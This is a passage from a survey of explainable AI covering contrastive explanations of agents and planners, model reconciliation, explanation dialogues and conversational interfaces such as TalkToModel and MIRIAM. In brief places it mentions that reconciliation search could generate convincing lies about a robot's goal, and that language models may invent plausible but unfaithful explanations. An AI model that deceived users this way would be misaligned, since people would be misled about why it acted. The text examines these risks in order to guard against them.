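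APΔS did worse, even though it formally guarantees that its answers hold under small changes to the model's weights. Of its answers, 94% survived such changes, but only 11% survived retraining from a new random start. The guarantee is correct but doesn't cover retraining, which changes more of a model's decisions. Small weight changes altered about 1% of the test predictions, while retraining on a resampled dataset altered about 5%.

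The credit data in the same study are more relevant to recourse, because people can't choose to have a different tumour. The problem was much smaller there, and 94.7% of the answers from APΔS survived on average over all eight kinds of change. The most robust method, RobX, never fell below 99.4% on any dataset. It moves the answer towards a real, safely approved case, so people have to change more. In the credit example, an income of 37.5 would have survived the change to 0.48, but the applicant would have needed an extra 1.5.

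This burden may not fall equally on everyone. In *Beyond Robust Algorithmic Recourse*, Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi (2026) ran 7,020 simulations on 39 datasets, in which people followed the advice and the owner then replaced the model. They also prove that stricter robustness pushes the advice towards regions of the data where favourable outcomes clearly dominate. Those regions mostly reflect the majority, so people from smaller groups receive advice to become more like the majority, and disparities between groups grow.

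Ganesh and colleagues argue that the model's owner should share responsibility for keeping its advice valid. When a lender updates its model, it can usually choose among several that are about equally accurate, and it could pick one under which its earlier advice still holds. The proposal is sensible for routine updates, which are the case their analysis covers. It would help less after a recession, when every accurate new model might reject people whom the old one would have approved. A lender could also promise in writing to honour its advice for a year, whatever the new model's score, and accept the occasional bad loan that results.

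## Contrastive explanation of plans and actions

If the passer-by asks why the delivery robot took the footbridge rather than waiting, the answer is that the expected wait was more than 30 seconds. The answer can leave out the person blocking the crossing, because the robot would wait only if the crossing were blocked. If the passer-by had expected the robot to drive straight over, the answer would have to mention that the crossing was blocked.

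To explain a prediction such as the 0.90, software can change an input and run the network again. An action also has consequences, so the software may have to work out what the robot would have done after waiting and when the parcel would have arrived. The method depends on whether the robot chooses its actions using stored goals, a planner, a learned policy or fixed rules.

### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

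A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that explicitly stores its beliefs, its goals and the plans it has committed to. People explain each other's behaviour in similar terms. Sado and colleagues give the example of a boy who opened the window because he believed someone was outside, or because he wanted to see who it was.

Developers can describe such an agent with a goal-plan tree. The ends of the branches are actions, and every other point is a goal. The branches below a goal are either steps that the agent must all carry out or alternatives from which it picks one, and an alternative can have a condition. The delivery robot's goal of getting across the road might have three alternatives, which it considers in this order:

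1. Drive over the crossing, if it is clear.
2. Wait at the kerb and then cross, if the wait is at most 30 seconds.
3. Take the footbridge.

An earlier method by Winikoff and others uses the tree to answer "why did you do X?" with three kinds of factor. Desires are the goals above the action in the tree. Beliefs are the conditions that made the action possible and the failed conditions that ruled out alternatives. Valuings are preferences for the chosen branch over other available branches.

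*Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) extends this to "why X instead of F?" by using the question to filter the full answer. In the example, an agent wants coffee. It can use the office kitchen if it has a staff card (its own or a colleague's), visit Ann's office if she is in, or pay at a shop. It fetches its own card and goes to the kitchen. The table shows the full answer to why it fetched its own card, and which factors remain if the foil is borrowing a colleague's.

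| Factor | Kind | Remains in the contrastive answer |
|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | Desire | No |
| It had its own card | Belief | Yes |
| A staff card was available | Belief | No |
| Ann was not in her office | Belief | No |
| It preferred its own card to a colleague's | Valuing | Yes |
| It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | Valuing | No |

The software first finds the lowest goal in the tree that is above both the action and the foil, which is where the agent chose between them. The explanation then leaves out the goals that the action and the foil have in common, the conditions on those goals, and any choices the agent made higher up. It also leaves out the conditions of earlier actions, since a person who asks about this action presumably found the earlier ones unsurprising. If the agent considers its alternatives in a fixed order, the software ignores those that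 come before the foil.

If the foil is waiting, the explanation for the delivery robot includes only the long wait. It leaves out the goal of delivering the parcel because waiting would serve that goal too, and it leaves out the blocked crossing because "drive over" comes before "wait" in the list. If the foil is driving over the crossing, the explanation includes both the blocked crossing and the long wait.

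If the user doesn't name a foil, the software works out an answer for every action that could have replaced the actual one and keeps every factor that appears in any of these answers. This is safe but makes the explanation longer.

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes and compared the lengths of the full and contrastive answers for every action and every valid foil. The median contrastive answer stayed roughly the same length once full answers had more than about ten factors. Contrastive answers were also much shorter for two example trees from a programming competition: a lift controller and a logistics program. The conditions in the random trees were meaningless, so the test on them measured only length.

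### The study of 104 people

Winikoff then tested the explanations on people recruited online. They read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a search-and-rescue drone. One group received full explanations, another received contrastive ones, and a third received none. Winikoff removed people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust, which left 104 of the 161 respondents.

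| Measure | Contrastive compared with full explanations |
|---|---|
| Trust in the pancake robot, out of 5 | Higher (median 3.5 against 3.0) |
| Trust in the drone, out of 5 | Higher (median 3.67 against 3.17) |
| Belief that the system acted correctly | Higher in two of six scenarios |
| Feeling of understanding the system | Higher in one of six scenarios |
| Rated quality and level of detail | No significant difference |
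| Preference when people saw both | Contrastive in two scenarios, full in two, no significant preference in two |

The difference in trust is the clearest result for contrastive explanations. The result on understanding is weak, because six independent tests at the 5% level have about a one in four chance of producing at least one false positive. The contrastive explanations were also shorter in every scenario, so people may have responded to the length rather than the contrast.

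Neither kind of explanation produced significantly more trust than no explanation. In two of the six scenarios, people who received a full explanation were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none. Winikoff suspects that overly long or complex explanations lower trust and confidence. This is plausible, since a full explanation of a simple action can make it look doubtful. For example, when the drone headed for a charging station with a low battery, the full explanation gave four reasons, including its goal of supporting search-and-rescue operations.

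Winikoff describes the systems in the study as trustworthy, so higher trust was a good outcome. The study didn't test whether contrastive explanations would also raise trust in a robot that had made a mistake.

### Replanning with the user's alternative

A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a goal and a list of possible actions, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. It doesn't normally record why it left something out. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, find out by making the planner include the user's alternative:

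1. Turn the question into a constraint, such as "Tom must load the second pallet".
2. Build the constraint into the problem. The software gives the loading action an extra effect, a marker that it has happened, and adds this marker to the goal.
3. Run the same planner on the new problem.
4. Check the new plan against the original problem, and show the user both plans with their differences and costs.

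In one example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry have to move two pallets. Tom passes the shelf with the second pallet early on, so a user might ask why Tom doesn't load it. The original plan takes 20.003 units of time, and the best plan the software finds with Tom loading the pallet takes 23.502, so the explanation is that the user's alternative would take about 3.5 units longer.

The delivery robot could answer the passer-by in the same way. If the footbridge adds 30 seconds to the trip, a plan that includes the 45-second wait would deliver the parcel 15 seconds later.

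Krarup and colleagues also showed plans to 15 people and classed about 90% of their 168 questions as contrastive. This figure probably overstates how often people have a definite alternative in mind. In about half of the contrastive questions, the foil was only that the plan would not include the action, which almost any question about why an action happened could imply.

A constraint can also fail to capture what the user meant by a question. When the question was why Tom didn't set up shelf 4, the planner had him set it up and then follow the original plan, for a total of 23.004. Krarup and colleagues then required the action to contribute to the goal. In the new plan, Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and picked it up again, which met the requirement but raised the total to 29.003. A user asking the question is unlikely to have had this plan in mind.

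The comparison between the original plan and the user's alternative is only as good as the planner. If the alternative comes out slower, that means only that the planner found nothing faster in the time it had. Krarup and colleagues generated 840 random questions about 12 planning problems. Answering them usually took at most a few seconds longer than making the original plan, but in 86 cases the planner found no plan within the time limit, which was three minutes for most problems. A user who gets no plan can't tell whether her alternative is impossible or the planner ran out of time. Sometimes the alternative was better than the original, and in one problem about moving and stacking crates, it shortened a plan of 256 units by 85.

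In a second study with 20 people, one group saw the two plans with the differences and costs highlighted, while the other saw them side by side without highlighting. The first group's median satisfaction was 4 out of 5, compared with 3 for the second. Some participants still wanted the logic behind an action. A comparison of costs shows them what their alternative would lead to, but they may have to work out for themselves which rule or fact raises its cost.

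### Correcting the user's picture of the robot

Sometimes a plan looks odd because the user is wrong about what the robot can do. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of Fetch, a robot that must tuck in its arm before it drives, or it could topple over. Fetch picks up a block, tucks in its arm, drives and puts the block down. Someone who doesn't know about the risk would expect it to drive without tucking in its arm. The explanation is the missing fact that driving requires a tucked arm.

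This approach is called model reconciliation. A model here is a description of the starting situation, the goal and the actions with their conditions, effects and costs. The software searches for the smallest set of corrections to the user's model that makes the robot's plan the best one in it:

$$\min_{\widehat M}\;\bigl|\widehat M\,\triangle\,M^H\bigr|\quad\text{such that}\quad C(\pi,\widehat M)=C^*(\widehat M)$$

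$M^H$ is the user's model, $\widehat M$ is the user's model after correction, and the triangle denotes the set of differences between them. $C(\pi,\widehat M)$ is the cost of the robot's plan $\pi$ in the corrected model, and $C^*(\widehat M)$ is the cost of the lowest-cost plan in that model. Every correction must match the robot's own model. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) uses the same definition of an explanation.

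The user doesn't have to name a foil, because her model already implies what she expected. Two people with the same question can need different answers. Suppose one passer-by thinks the wait will be only 10 seconds. She needs to know that the prediction was 45 seconds. Another knows the prediction but thinks the footbridge adds two minutes, so he needs to know that it adds only 30 seconds.

The smallest explanation can become insufficient when the user learns more. Fetch must also lower its body before driving, which happens automatically when it tucks in its arm. If the user later learns that the body must be low but doesn't know that tucking in the arm lowers it, she will expect a separate lowering step, and the plan will puzzle her again. Chakraborti and colleagues therefore also search for the smallest explanation that remains sufficient whatever other facts the user learns. In one test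 problem with ten differences between the models, the smallest explanation contained two corrections and took 19 seconds to find, while the more durable one contained three and took over 18 minutes.

Search time also rises steeply with the number of differences. In one problem, finding the smallest explanation took 18 seconds for three differences and nearly two hours for ten. Approximate methods can shorten the search, but they may not find corrections that fully account for the plan.

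Chakraborti and colleagues assume that the software has the user's model and that the user can work out the best plan as well as the planner can. A company might know what it has taught its own remote supervisors, but it knows almost nothing about a passer-by. The follow-up *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (2018) points out that even with a model of the user, it is hard to account for her reasoning abilities and preferences. Several explanations can also be equally small, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) reports that people don't value them equally.

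Chakraborti and colleagues acknowledge that the same search could produce convincing lies if developers dropped the requirement that corrections match the robot's model. The operator's story about keeping the crossing free for pedestrians would be such a lie, because it would make the detour look sensible to the passer-by by giving her a false belief about the robot's goal.

### Learned policies

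An agent that has learned its policy by trial and error may have no plan or goal-plan tree to search, but software can still simulate what would follow from a different choice. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, turn the user's foil into a second policy by adding a bonus to the values the agent has learned:

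$$Q_f(s,a)=Q_t(s,a)+Q_I(s,a)$$

$Q_t$ is the total reward the agent has learned to expect from action $a$ in situation $s$, and $Q_I$ is the bonus for doing what the user suggested. The bonus is large enough to change the agent's choice now, but it shrinks in situations further from the present one. A robot with a bonus for waiting would wait at the kerb and then gradually return to its usual behaviour.

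The software simulates both policies for a number of steps. Other trained programs translate the results into terms people understand, such as "next to a wall" or "in a trap". The explanation lists the consequences that occur only under the agent's real policy. This method requires a simulation of the environment. If the software has to learn one, errors in it can make the predicted consequences wrong.

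In a pilot survey, van der Waa and colleagues showed 82 people example explanations for an agent crossing a small grid. Participants preferred explanations of the overall policy to explanations of a single action, and more information to less. The best next step was usually obvious in this grid, so they may have had little use for an explanation of it.

*What Did You Think Would Happen?* (2020) uses the agent's second-best action as the foil and subtracts that action's expected outcomes from those of the best action. In a taxi simulation, the results were noticeably fuzzier when the agent used a neural network than when it stored its values in a table. The second-best action is easy to find, but it may not be the one the user expected.

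Another option is a causal model. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) uses one to explain an agent that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. People first draw a graph of what affects what. For example, supply depots allow more soldiers, who destroy more enemy units and buildings. During training, software learns equations for how strongly each action affects the next thing in the graph.

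Suppose a user asks why the agent built a supply depot rather than barracks. The software traces the chain of effects from each action to the final goals and compares the agent's present situation with one in which barracks would be the right choice. The agent has one supply depot, and under the equations it should build barracks when it has three. The explanation is therefore that the agent needs more supply depots to destroy more units and buildings.

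In a study with 120 people, these explanations helped participants predict the agent's actions better than two other kinds did, but had no significant effect on trust. The explanations also depend on a graph that people drew, so they will omit any important link missing from it.

Simulations and causal models both explain an action by describing what it leads to. Such an explanation may only justify the action rather than show why the agent chose it, because a network can learn that an action is valuable without representing any of its consequences.

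The methods so far explain particular choices. In *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?*, Narayanan, Lage and Doshi-Velez (2022) tested contrastive explanations of a whole policy. Participants memorised "Alice's" simple rule for moving through a maze, then used decision trees to predict what another agent would do. Some branches of the contrastive trees ended in "same as Alice" instead of an action.

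People generally did better with complete trees when these were no larger than the contrastive ones. When the contrastive trees were much smaller, there was no significant difference. Having to recall Alice's rule probably cancelled out the benefit of a shorter tree. The passer-by doesn't have this burden, because the foil is what she expected. But an operator who explains how a new version of the robot differs from the old one should make sure people remember the old one.

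### Inferring the foil from context

In a system of fixed rules, finding the rule that fired is easy, but finding the one the user expected is harder. Herbold, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2024), in *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems*, built software for smart homes and offices that guesses. It gives each rule that could have produced a different result up to four scores:

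- how many conditions it shares with the rule that fired, as a fraction of all the different conditions in the two rules
- whether the user created it
- how often it has fired
- how often the system has explained it to her before

The software then ranks the rules by how close their scores are to the best in each category and how far from the worst. In one test, a light outside a meeting room is orange because the room is occupied. Alice has just seen people leave and expects green. Her rule for an empty room scores 0.83 out of 1, ahead of a rule that turns off the lights in the evening (0.45) and Bob's rule that turns them blue when rain is likely at lunchtime (0.36). When Bob asks about the same orange light on a rainy day, the software picks his rain rule instead.

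The explanation then names the expected colour, but it gives Alice and Bob the same reason, that the room is occupied. This is enough for Alice, but it doesn't fully answer Bob's question, because the condition for his rule was also met and he still doesn't know why the other rule took priority. The software inferred his foil correctly but didn't use it to select the cause.

Herbold and colleagues tried the software on four scenarios of their own, not with users. They decided what the user in each scenario expected and made up some of the scores. Two of the scores would be useless for a passer-by, who has written no rules for the delivery robot and has probably never asked it for an explanation. The number of shared conditions might still help. Waiting and taking the footbridge both require a blocked crossing, while driving over requires a clear one, so the software would correctly pick waiting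 as the action the passer-by expected.

### When the foil is wrong

All of these methods need a foil, and they get it in different ways.

| Method | Where the foil comes from | How it can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering a goal-plan tree (Winikoff) | The user names it, or the software covers every valid alternative | Covering every alternative makes the answer longer |
| Replanning (Krarup and colleagues) | The user picks a question and fills in the action | The planner includes the action in a way she didn't mean |
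| Model reconciliation (Chakraborti and colleagues) | The user's model implies it | The software has the wrong model of her |
| Comparing the two best actions (*What Did You Think Would Happen?*) | The agent's second-best action | She expected something else |
| Ranking rules (Herbold and colleagues) | The software guesses from context | The wrong rule comes first |

A wrong foil can produce an explanation that is true but useless. In one of Winikoff's scenarios, the robot flips a pancake with a spatula and explains, "I have a spatula". This explains why it didn't throw the pancake into the air. But people who wondered why it flipped the pancake at that moment needed to know that the first side was ready, and the filter had removed that reason. Most people preferred the full explanation in this scenario, and Winikoff thinks it plausible that the wrong foil was why.

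A wrong foil can also hide a fault. Suppose the robot takes the footbridge because a cardboard cut-out caused its perception network to wrongly classify the crossing as blocked. The passer-by sees an empty crossing and wonders why the robot didn't drive straight over. If the software uses waiting as the foil, it will explain only that the wait would have been too long. It will leave out the perception error that caused the detour, because the crossing is recorded as blocked whether the robot waits or takes the footbridge.

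Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil, which is the most reliable approach if they have time. When the software has to guess the foil, it should at least state its guess. For example, a robot might tell a passer-by, "I took the footbridge rather than waiting because the wait was over 30 seconds." If she wanted to know why it didn't drive across, she can tell that it has answered the wrong question and ask again.

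## Conversational explanation: answering questions in turn

If the robot guesses the wrong foil, the passer-by can correct it only if the robot accepts further questions. In a conversational explanation, she can choose the foil herself, ask for more or less detail, and object when an answer seems wrong. The software no longer has to predict everything she wants to know, but it has to interpret each question and choose a method to answer it. The table shows three questions about the detour, each of which needs a different method.

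| The passer-by's question | Method | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why is the robot taking the footbridge? | Rule trace | It scored "person on crossing" at 0.90, so the crossing counts as blocked, and the expected wait of 45 seconds is over the limit of 30 |
| Why doesn't it just wait? | Contrast | The expected wait is over 30 seconds |
| Why did it conclude that someone was there? | Feature attribution | Compared with an empty crossing, shape added 0.433 to the score, and distance and movement added 0.183 each |

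She could have stopped after the second answer, as most passers-by probably would. An engineer might go straight to the third.

What people learn from a conversational explanation depends on what they think to ask. Few passers-by would ask what the 0.433 is relative to, so the software has to mention the empty crossing without being asked. The software also needs a way to handle objections, because if the thing on the crossing were a cardboard cut-out, the most useful thing a passer-by could say would be that it isn't a person.

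### Rules for an explanation dialogue

A dialogue protocol is a set of rules for which moves each side may make in this kind of exchange, in what order, and when the dialogue ends. In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) derived one from 398 recorded dialogues, taken from journalists' interviews, chatbot transcripts, Reddit question-and-answer sessions and supreme court hearings. They labelled each passage by its function, such as a why question or a counter-argument, and worked out which functions follow which.

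| Rule | In the protocol | With the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A question, or an explanation that nobody asked for | She asks about the footbridge |
| Moves while explaining | Explain, explain further, acknowledge, ask a question back | The robot asks whether she expected it to wait or to drive straight over |
| Moves while arguing | Accept the argument, counter it, explain further | She objects that the wait is never 45 seconds, and the robot cites its prediction |
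| Ending | An explanation or acknowledgement ends the explaining; accepting or countering ends the arguing | She walks on after the second answer |

When a question leaves its foil unstated, the explainer can ask what it is, whereas the methods in the previous section had to guess. The protocol also treats an argument as a dialogue inside the explanation, and the two sides return to the explanation when the argument is over.

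Most of the recorded types of dialogue ended more often with an explanation than with an acknowledgement. So a program can't take the end of a conversation as a sign that the person has understood, though she may have acknowledged something earlier. People also argued in nearly every type of conversation with other people but hardly at all with chatbots, which may only reflect what the chatbots of the time could do.

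Madumal and colleagues then tried the protocol on 14 people playing Ticket to Ride, a game about building railway routes. A software agent predicted the opponent's plans partly from the opponent's eye movements, and a hidden human put its predictions into words. Of the 101 dialogues, 96 followed the protocol. In the other five, parts of the dialogue overlapped, for example when a player asked a question and started an argument before getting a reply. The hidden human had instructions to follow the protocol, so only the players were free to break it, which makes the result weaker than it looks. The result also doesn't show whether the players understood the explanations.

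Many protocols also include commitments, which Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra (2025) describe in *An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* as statements that a participant has to stay consistent with throughout the dialogue. If the robot has told the passer-by that the expected wait was 45 seconds, it can't say 20 seconds two answers later without withdrawing the first figure. Madumal and colleagues left commitments undefined because they couldn't observe them in the recordings. This is a problem for anyone who builds software on the protocol, since answers that each sound fine can still contradict one another.

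Two older designs try to check whether the person has understood. The philosopher Douglas Walton's design follows the explanation with an examination, a separate dialogue that tests the person's understanding. The design by Arioua and colleagues keeps a list of the points the person doesn't yet understand, and the explanation succeeds when the list is empty. For the delivery robot, an examination could include asking a new remote supervisor what the robot would do at a blocked crossing with a 20-second wait. This would be tedious for a passer-by but reasonable in training.

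Shaheen and colleagues designed their own protocol for doctors discussing a diagnosis, and it separates three requests that people often word in the same way. A passer-by who asks "Why is the crossing blocked?" may accept that it is blocked and want the cause. This is a request to explain, and the answer is that the network detected a person. If she doubts that it is blocked, she is asking the robot to justify the claim with evidence such as the camera image. If she doesn't know what the robot means by "blocked", she needs a clarification, which is that the score was above 0.80. Software that always responds with the rule would satisfy only the request for clarification.

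### Finding the point of disagreement

In *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue*, Dennis and Oren (2021) designed a dialogue for belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents. The agent and the user each gradually reveal a trace, a record of what each takes to have happened, until they find a point where the traces diverge or conclude that they agree. The journal version (Dennis and Oren, 2022) allows the two sides to have different views of the agent's program as well as its surroundings.

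Here is how such a dialogue might go for the delivery robot and a passer-by who expected it to wait.

| Step | Robot's trace | Passer-by's trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone is on the crossing | The same |
| 2 | The crossing is blocked | The same |
| 3 | The wait will be 45 seconds | The wait will be about 10 seconds |
| 4 | Take the footbridge | Wait at the kerb |

The dialogue can stop at step 3, since the different waits account for the different actions. Model reconciliation would find the same point, but it requires a model of her beliefs beforehand, whereas in the dialogue she supplies them as they are needed.

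The method would also expose the cardboard cut-out error that the wrong foil hid. If the passer-by can see that the crossing is empty, the two traces diverge at step 1. But the dialogue only locates the disagreement, so somebody still has to look at the camera image to find out which side is right. The dialogue also requires more of the user than a single question does, because she has to know what she expected at each step.

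Other researchers model the explanation as an argument. Shaheen and colleagues summarise a design by Prakken and Ratsma for explaining the decisions of programs that sort cases into two classes, such as a lender's approvals and refusals. A defender supports the program's decision by citing a similar case from the training data with the same outcome. An opponent attacks with a counterexample or points to a difference between the cited case and the present one. The explanation succeeds if the defender can answer every attack the opponent could make.

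Suppose the lender from the earlier example has refused an applicant with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, in thousands of euros. The defender cites a past applicant with an income of 29 and a debt of 11 whom the lender also refused. The opponent cites one with an income of 31 and a debt of 6 who got a loan. The defender can reply that the second person owed much less. The exchange resembles how lawyers argue from precedent, and the applicant may find it easier to challenge than a formula. But the lender's program never compared her with either person. The argument justifies the decision, and Prakken and Ratsma don't intend it to explain the program's reasoning.

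Stepin's protocol is more closely tied to the classifier, because the dialogue gives the user both factual and counterfactual explanations of the classifier's output. A loan applicant can learn why the lender refused her, then ask what would have changed the decision.

A program that can argue with users also has to concede when the evidence supports their objections. In one of the Ticket to Ride dialogues, a player objected that the opponent was heading for El Paso, and the agent agreed because eye-tracking data showed that the opponent was by then looking at El Paso. If an explainer agreed with every objection, its explanations would end up describing the user's beliefs instead of the system.

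### Turning questions into methods

Protocols specify who may say what, but something still has to produce the answers. Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system that does so for models trained on tables of data, such as patient records. It answers a question in three steps:

1. A language model translates the question into a command in a small programming language. Its training data are 20,000 to 40,000 pairs of questions and commands, which the software generates from templates. A filter stops the model from writing anything that isn't a valid command.
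2. The system runs the command. It might select a group of patients, change a value and predict again, score the features, or search for counterfactuals.
3. The system inserts the results into sentences that the developers wrote in advance.

Some commands refer back to earlier ones. After a question about patients over 30, the user can ask how important body mass index is "for these people", and the system reuses the age filter. The developers found that their language could express 30 of 31 typical questions about AI systems, which were compiled from interviews with product designers.

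TalkToModel also chooses the attribution method. It runs LIME with four different settings and KernelSHAP, makes small random changes to the features that each one ranks highest, and keeps the explanation whose top features change the prediction most. This spares users a choice that many practitioners make arbitrarily, but users do not see that the methods disagreed. The chosen explanation is also the best by only one measure of faithfulness, and a different one might have scored highest on another measure.

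The translation step was the weak point. The best language model produced exactly the right command for between 63.5% and 76.8% of test questions, depending on the dataset. For questions that combined commands in ways absent from its training data, it did so for only 24.1% to 51.2%. These models were small by today's standards, and newer ones would probably do much better. The remaining errors are hard to notice, though, because a wrong command is still valid. If the system mistook "over 30" for "under 30", the user would get a correct figure for the wrong patients.

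Asking users to confirm the interpretation is only a partial remedy. In an experiment described in *Automation Bias with a Conversational Interface*, people typed reports to a conversational agent and then accepted or rejected its interpretation of them. The paper attributes their mistakes to the agent being right 92% of the time, which led some people to accept its misinterpretations too. TalkToModel repeats the group and the changed value in its answer, so an attentive user can at least check them.

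Slack and colleagues compared the system with a popular point-and-click dashboard. They recruited 45 healthcare workers, nearly all with no background in machine learning, and 13 people with graduate-level training in it. Everyone answered ten multiple-choice questions about a model that predicts diabetes, five with each tool. One question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient's prediction.

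| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
| Healthcare workers: correct, of those answered | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: correct, of those answered | 62.5% | 100% |
| Median time per question | 158.8 seconds | 76.3 seconds |

These differences are large, and they apply to experts too. Much of the difficulty with the dashboard was in navigating it. People made nearly half of all the mistakes on two questions about the most important features for one patient, because they had to open the right tab, select the patient and sort the features, steps they can avoid by typing the question.

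The experiment tested whether people could find a fact that the tool could supply, after the researchers had told them what to look for. Engineers do this as part of their work, but the experiment doesn't show that participants would have asked the right questions themselves or noticed when the diabetes model was wrong. Only 53.8% of the machine-learning group said they would rather use TalkToModel in future, compared with 73.3% of the healthcare workers. One of the experts would "almost always rather look at the data" than get an answer within seconds.

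### Language models that word the explanation

TalkToModel uses a language model only to interpret the user's question. Its developers chose prewritten sentences for the answers because a language model that writes freely can generate made-up claims. Giving the language model more to do can make the conversation more natural, but each added task increases that risk.

| What the language model does | What can go wrong | How to check it |
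|---|---|---|
| Chooses an explanation tool and passes on the result unchanged | It picks the wrong tool, or asks about the wrong case | Display the call next to the answer |
| Rewrites the result in its own words | It adds causes or comparisons, or drops a condition | Compare each claim with the tool's output |
| Answers without a tool | It invents the whole explanation | Run separate tests on the system |

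Rewriting is the hardest of these to check, since most of the text will be right. Suppose the attribution tool returns the three scores for the pedestrian, and the model writes that shape mattered most, "so a less person-like shape would have scored lower". That is true of the simple three-input network, but Shapley values don't in general predict what a small change to an input would do, so the model has added a prediction that isn't in the tool's output. A program can easily check that the figures in the text match that output, but it is much harder to check whether the text draws valid conclusions from them.

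A language model that answers unaided has even less information. If it had no part in the robot's decision and no access to the log, it can only guess, and a guess such as "to keep the crossing free for pedestrians" would sound right. If the model did make the decision, its account of its own steps is as doubtful as its written reasoning.

The safest approach is probably for the delivery robot to use a language model to interpret the passer-by's question and choose the method, but to report the score, the wait and the two limits in fixed sentences. The conversation would be a little stiff, but it would be clear where the figures came from.

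### A chat interface for underwater vehicles

Helen Hastie and colleagues at Heriot-Watt University in Edinburgh built a conversational interface for autonomous underwater vehicles, which survey the seabed around oil platforms and look for mines. *MIRIAM* (2018) describes it as a prototype that joins a chatbot to a command-and-control display. Operators need explanations more than they would for a vehicle on land, because they can't see the vehicle, underwater communication is slow and patchy, and the vehicle may depart from its plan when currents change or its sensors find something new.

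The chatbot, also called MIRIAM, runs beside SeeTrack, a commercial display from SeeByte that shows a map and a status table. An operator can type questions about a vehicle's battery, its progress or the time left in the mission, and MIRIAM also sends warnings about faults without being asked. Hand-written rules interpret the questions and templates word the answers. Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues report in *Explainable Autonomy* (2018) that customers such as the military preferred this approach to statistical methods, whose wording varies.

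MIRIAM answers "why" questions using a decision tree rather than the vehicle's own software. An expert watched videos of missions and explained the vehicle's behaviour aloud, and the researchers turned these explanations into the tree. When an operator asks a question, MIRIAM compares the tree with the mission so far and lists the reasons that fit, each with high, medium or low confidence. *Explain Yourself* (Chiyah Garcia, Robb and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a vehicle that is spiralling upwards. MIRIAM first offers two reasons with medium confidence, that the vehicle is getting a satellite position fix or that it is moving to a safe depth. When the operator asks again later, more data have arrived and MIRIAM gives only the position fix, with high confidence. MIRIAM can also answer "why not" questions, for example by explaining that a vehicle hadn't taken a position fix because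 the rules of the mission forbade it on that leg.

This approach needs no access to the vehicle's controls, so it works with any vehicle, including one that a neural network controls. For the same reason, nothing guarantees that its explanations are faithful. The tree is a surrogate built from one expert's understanding. If a vehicle surfaces because of a software fault the expert never encountered, MIRIAM may still give a position fix as the reason. Chiyah Garcia and colleagues expect the explanations to suit operators because the expert is also an operator. The explanations should therefore be easy for operators to accept, even when they rest on a mistake that the expert and the operators share.

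*Keep Me in the Loop* (Robb, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues, 2018) tested the interface on 16 people who worked for the display's manufacturer. The participants followed a simulated mission at eight times normal speed. The experimenter paused it to ask eight questions, such as whether the battery would last until the recovery point, and participants reported whether they had got each answer from the chat or the display. They knew the display well but used the chat more, for a median of six answers compared with four for the display. Those who used the chat more also answered more questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.72 after adjusting for how much each person favours spatial images.

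In a summary for the seminar report *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (Greenyer, Lochau and Vogel, 2019), the group later cited this work as showing that a conversational agent can increase operators' awareness of the situation. The study can't establish that, because every participant had both the chat and the display, so there was no comparison group. The more capable operators may have just found the chat more convenient. MIRIAM answered 86.4% of queries appropriately, or 78.8% counting misspelt questions and ones outside its subject. One participant complained that it could report a "general electric fault" but couldn't explain what that was. This is a request for clarification, and the developers added definitions to later versions.

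In a second study, Chiyah Garcia and colleagues had 21 underwater-vehicle specialists watch videos of an operator questioning MIRIAM, with the explanations in one of three styles. The specialists rated how much the explanations had improved their understanding, from 1 to 7.

| Style | Average rating of understanding | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Several reasons, each in brief | 5.86 | 72.0% |
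| Several reasons, each in detail | 5.31 | 76.7% |
| The most likely reason only, in detail | 5.00 | 68.4% |

The brief list did significantly better on understanding, while the differences in trust could be due to chance. Specialists may not need the detail, and a passer-by might rate the styles differently. In one video, giving a single reason made MIRIAM seem inconsistent because the most likely reason changed between the first answer and the second. A protocol with commitments would have required MIRIAM to withdraw the first reason explicitly.

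This is thin evidence because the study had only seven people per style, involved no actual conversation and relied on participants' own ratings of what they understood. *Natural Language Interaction to Facilitate Mental Models of Remote Robots* (2020), a later paper from the same line of work, reports only that the explanations "marginally improved" operators' understanding of the vehicles.

### Conversation and unearned trust

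He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025), in *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, tested what happens when people have to decide whether to follow an AI system's advice. Their 306 participants judged ten loan applications. For each one they decided alone, then saw the AI's prediction and could change their minds. The AI was right on 70% of the applications. One group saw only the prediction. The others could also explore the same five kinds of explanation, including SHAP scores, counterfactuals and a decision path, through different interfaces:

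- a dashboard with a tab for each method
- a chat in which people chose questions from buttons and menus
- the same chat, adapted to bring up the three features that the person had named as most important for her own decision
- a chat with the language model GPT-4, which ran the explanation methods and described the results in its own words

The table gives each group's averages.

| Interface | Decisions correct | Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | Kept their own answer when they were right and the AI was wrong | Minutes taken |
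|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanations | 62% | 35% | 57% | 22 |
| Dashboard | 65% | 50% | 29% | 34 |
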